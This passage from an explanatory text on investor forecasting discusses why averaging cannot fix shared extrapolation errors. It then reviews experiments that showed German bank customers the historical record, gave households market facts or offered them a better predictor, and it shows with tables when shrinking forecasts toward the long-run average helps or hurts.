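Averaging didn't correct these forecasts, though it would have corrected those of the Dutch types. The consensus ranking was the average of everyone's answers, and it was wrong because most participants erred in the same direction.

Buying the stocks that contestants ranked low and selling those they ranked high would have earned 0.07% a day, or about 18% a year, after adjusting for well-known patterns in stock returns. Trading costs would take much of that because the rankings change every week, and the contests cover less than two years, a short record. Da and colleagues therefore applied the same weights on past returns to stocks outside the contests over a longer period. Stocks with higher predicted rankings again had lower returns, even among the largest,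 which are the cheapest to trade. In the contests, the effect was stronger for stocks with little ownership by large institutions, where fewer professionals trade against the extrapolators.

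## Correcting forecasts that lean too much on the recent past

Averaging can't remove a mistake that most forecasters share, so a correction has to change either what people believe or the numbers they give. Researchers have tried to change beliefs by showing people the historical record, by telling them current facts about the market, and by offering a better predictor than last year's return. Simple arithmetic can also adjust the forecasts afterwards, without changing beliefs.

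### Showing people the historical record

In September and October 2019, Laudenbach and colleagues invited 14,000 customers of a German online bank to a survey, and 2,083 completed it. The analysis excludes people who gave extreme forecasts or answered very quickly or slowly, leaving 1,961. Customers considered all the times in the past 50 years when the DAX had lost more than 20% in twelve months, and estimated its average return over the following twelve months. They did the same for five other ranges of past returns, up to gains of more than 20%. Because the questions gave everyone the same past returns, not knowing what the market did last year couldn't distort the answers.

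On average, customers estimated that returns were 13.5% after the worst years and 3.8% after the best. The true averages for the six ranges were all between 7.4% and 9.5%, with no steady pattern. The researchers compared each person's estimates for the three ranges of gains with those for the three ranges of losses. By this measure, 52.5% of customers expected reversal by more than 4 points, 15.6% expected continuation by at least 4 points, and the rest were in between. But in 2022 general population surveys that asked the same questions, extrapolators outnumbered mean reverters by 30% to 18% in Germany and 34% to 19% in the US.

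Memories of crashes may explain why so many of the bank's customers were contrarians. In a separate survey of 208 customers, more than half mentioned a particular episode, most often the financial crisis of 2007–09. Those who recalled a market reversal were 20 percentage points more likely to be mean reverters. A complete record corrects for this by including the ordinary years that people tend not to recall.

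A random half of the customers then saw the true average return for each range next to their own estimate. They also read that large investors would quickly exploit any predictable pattern. The other half learned only that the overall average was 8.5%. Both groups therefore knew the average return, but only the first knew how little it depended on the previous year's return.

Customers who saw the historical record raised their forecast for the next year by 0.09 to 0.14 points, depending on the version of the test, for each point by which they had underestimated average returns after a year like the last one. A customer who believed this average was 2% when it was actually 9% would therefore raise their forecast by 0.6 to 1 point. The change is small, but forecasts had depended only weakly on these beliefs to begin with. Before the treatment, customers whose estimate of the average was one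 point higher gave forecasts only 0.13 points higher, so seeing the record seems to have removed most of the belief's influence. It also reduced disagreement: the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of forecasts fell from 15 points to 10.6, while in the control group it stayed at 15.

About four weeks later, 903 of these customers answered again, before seeing the figures a second time. Those who had seen the record had moved their estimates of past returns about a quarter of the way to the truth, and the effect on their forecasts was at least as large as before. Right after the treatment, extrapolators agreed much less with a statement that gains are more likely after a rise in the market. Four weeks later this change had vanished, but few extrapolators took part in the follow-up, so the result is imprecise.

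The crash of early 2020 tested whether the lesson affected trading. Between mid-February and mid-March, the DAX's return over the past year went from about 17% to about -23%. After that fall, contrarians should have wanted to buy and extrapolators should have held back. Contrarians who had seen the record were less likely to be net buyers than contrarians who hadn't, while extrapolators who had seen it bought more than those who hadn't. Over the four weeks, seeing the record changed the gap in net purchases between contrarians and extrapolators by about 1.4% of the money customers held at the bank, or roughly €800 for someone with the average €55,000.

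That shift is larger than it should be, because contrarians in the control group bought only about 0.5% more than extrapolators, and a lesson that erased this difference would have shifted it by only that much. The margin of error includes a 0.5% effect, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Everyone in the treatment group who took the follow-up also saw the figures a second time, so the study can't show whether the effect of a single viewing would have lasted five months.

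The contrarians who bought less were acting on sound information, but they may have lost money as a result, since the researchers classify the 2020 crash as an episode in which returns reversed. The historical record was also more consistent with a mild belief in reversal than the six averages suggested. For the whole German market from 1969 to 2021, the correlation between one year's return and the next was -0.13, with a standard error of 0.11. If returns in the two outermost ranges averaged about -28% and 30%, the average customer's estimates imply a b of roughly -0.17. The average belief was therefore within the margin of error of the historical correlation, though many individual beliefs were far outside it.

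### Correct facts that push forecasts the wrong way

Beutel and Weber (2025), in *Beliefs and Portfolios*, gave people facts about the current state of the market instead of a lesson about how returns behave. According to the trial registration, they surveyed a representative sample of German households from September to December 2020. They gave households different facts, such as the market's past performance or its price-earnings ratio (the price of shares divided by the companies' yearly earnings), and then measured how forecasts changed.

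Households overreacted. On average, those who learned that recent returns had been high raised their forecasts. An earlier abstract on a Toulouse School of Economics (2023) seminar page describes households as extrapolating past returns and earnings growth too far. The average household also seems to have taken a high price-earnings ratio as a good sign. This is the opposite of the academic consensus, which holds that the market tends to do poorly over the next business cycle when the ratio is high (Hombert, 2021, *Belief Formation In The Stock Market*).

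Accurate information can make a forecast worse because people combine it with their own forecasting rule. Suppose someone has a b of 0.3 and a long-run average of 9.5%, and wrongly thinks the market rose 2% last year, then learns that it rose 20%.

| | Belief about last year | Forecast | Distance from the best forecast if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fact | 2% | 7.25% | 2.25 points too low |
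| After the fact | 20% | 12.65% | 3.15 points too high |

If returns have no autocorrelation, learning last year's return improves an extrapolator's or a contrarian's forecast only when the true figure is closer to the long-run average than the one they had in mind. If it is further away, learning it makes their forecast worse. The effect on forecasts can be large because people are often badly wrong about the past year's return. In the 2022 surveys, the average error was 19 points among the German public and 13.5 points among the bank's customers.

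Valuation can mislead people in the same way. In Thesmar and Verner's data, a rise in the market from 20 to 25 times average earnings was associated with later returns about 1.2 percentage points a year lower. The forecast of someone who doesn't know about the rise will therefore be 1.2 points too high. If they hear about it, take it as a sign of strong companies and add a point, their forecast will be 2.2 points too high. People who overlook how prices adjust to good news are likely to make this second mistake.

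Facts can also increase disagreement. Dutch persistence and mean-reversion types who think last year's return was average will both forecast 9.5%. If they learn that the market actually gained 20%, the persistence type's forecast rises to 16.4% and the mean-reversion type's falls to 3.4%. In Azarmsa and Beutel's model, which Beutel summarizes online, an authority that wants to do the most good should publish everything it knows only if investors form their beliefs in similar and nearly rational ways. Otherwise it may do better to publish nothing, because the information can drive investors' beliefs further apart.

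The mistake matters more if people act on it. Beutel and Weber also asked households to divide money between investments in a hypothetical exercise, and their choices responded to their beliefs about as strongly as a standard portfolio model predicts. The exercise was part of the same survey, so it measures only the immediate response.

Teaching people what returns have followed high valuations in the past avoids the problem. In 2022, Laudenbach and colleagues repeated their experiment with 693 of the bank's customers, using the price-dividend ratio. Returns on the German market had averaged about 13% after years when the ratio was 50 or below, and 6.7% after years when it was above 50. Customers had expected a much smaller difference. Those who saw the figures became much more likely to agree that low returns follow high ratios, and their forecasts moved 0.11 to 0.21 points for each point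 of error in their earlier beliefs.

### Offering a better predictor

People may extrapolate partly because last year's return is the only number they have. Andries, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Return Predictability, Expectations, and Investment*, at the University of Toulouse Capitole and online. In each of 20 rounds, participants saw a chart of an invented index's returns and a second series called "Variable A". The returns had no autocorrelation in any round. In ten rounds Variable A predicted the next return about as well as the dividend-price ratio had predicted five-year returns on American shares, and in the other ten it had no predictive power. Participants knew that Variable A would help in some rounds, but not which ones.

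In each round, participants judged whether Variable A was useful, forecast the next return, and divided 100 units of money between the index and cash. They recognized useful rounds 82% of the time and useless ones 70% of the time. The analysis excludes people who judged Variable A correctly in fewer than 12 rounds (37 of 94 online participants and 8 of 120 finance students), which leaves 169 people.

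| What participants thought of Variable A | Change in forecast per extra point of last return | Change in forecast per extra point of Variable A | Average distance from the actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.18 | About 0 | 10.7 points |
| Useful | About 0 | 0.37 | 7.7 points |

The same people extrapolated in some rounds and not in others, depending on whether they thought they had something better to use. Forecasts were more accurate in useful rounds partly because those rounds were less random. Someone who knew the rules would have missed by about 5.9 points in useful rounds and 7.2 in useless ones. That 1.3-point gap accounts for less than half of the 3-point difference in the table.

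Participants extrapolated less only while Variable A seemed to work as a predictor. Once it looked useless, they went back to extrapolating, so the experiment taught them nothing lasting about past returns. They also seem to have had some doubts about their extrapolation. They put about 1.4 more units into the index when the last return raised their forecast by a point, compared with 3.2 more when Variable A did.

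Real investors would have more trouble doing this. Variable A predicted about a third of the variation in returns, and in any given round it was either useful or not. Real valuation measures predict returns much less well over a single year. Investors who stop extrapolating and follow a poor predictor instead will still make errors, from a different source.

### Shrinking a forecast towards the long-run average

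The mechanical correction keeps only part of the distance between a forecast and the long-run average:

corrected forecast = m + k × (forecast - m)

A k of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a k of 0 replaces it with the long-run average. For example, a Dutch persistence type who forecasts 16.4% after a 20% year is 6.9 points above a long-run average of 9.5%. A k of 0.5 lowers the forecast to about 13%, and a k of 0.15 lowers it to about 10.5%.

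The best k is r/b, because multiplying b by r/b gives r, the correct reaction. This ratio equals the slope from regressing actual returns on a person's forecasts. For the Dutch persistence type, the best k is 0.15 if r is 0.1. Careless answers lower the best k further, because part of each forecast's distance from the average is then noise. With random scatter of 5.5 points, as in the RAND panel, it is about 0.12.

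Nobody knows r exactly for yearly stock returns, but a small k works well across the plausible range. By the error formula, setting k to 0.15 cuts the persistence type's typical error from 21.6% to 18.1% if r is 0, and from 19.8% to 17.8% if r is 0.17. For a contrarian, r/b is negative whenever r is positive, so the simplest choice is to set k to 0.

### When shrinking makes forecasts worse

Shrinking helps only if the forecast overreacts. The next table applies it to the AR(1) experiments of Afrouzi and colleagues, using participants' reactions at each level of persistence. Errors are percentages of the series' standard deviation and exclude random scatter.

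| True persistence | Participants' b | Best k | Error, uncorrected | Error with k = 0.5 | Error with the best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 109.7% | 102.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 106.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 98.8% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 83.8% | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 61.0% | 69.2% | 60.0% |

Halving the distance to the average improves the first four forecasts and makes the last one about 13% less accurate. In general, halving helps if the best k is below 0.75 and reduces accuracy if it is above. Many economic series, such as interest rates and unemployment, are much more persistent than stock returns, so a correction that suits the stock market could make a forecast of next year's interest rate much less accurate.

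Shrinking forecasts toward the average also does harm when people underuse good information. In the Toulouse experiment, forecasts moved 0.37 points for each point of Variable A, while the correct response in a useful round was 1. About 27% of the rounds that participants judged useful were useless, so the best average response given their judgments was about 0.73. These forecasts needed to be about twice as far from the average, and halving that distance would have made the error larger.

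Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Using a single k for all of a person's forecasts will therefore improve some and worsen others. It is safer to estimate a separate k for each kind of forecast, or at least to shrink only forecasts based on weak evidence, such as last year's return.

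The long-run average used for the correction can be wrong too. Shrinking the RAND pessimists' forecasts towards their own usual level of -5.6% would leave most of the error, while shrinking them towards the Dow's historical 7.3% would remove much of it. But the historical average is uncertain by a couple of percentage points, and future returns may be lower than past ones.

The correction applies to forecasts of returns, not prices. Suppose an index has averaged 90 over the past decade and now stands at 120, and someone forecasts 130 for next year, a return of 8.3%. Moving the price forecast halfway to its average gives 110, a loss of 8.3%. Moving the return forecast halfway to a long-run average of 9.5% gives 8.9%, or an index of about 131. Correcting the price turns a forecast close to the long-run average return into a forecast of strong mean-reversion.
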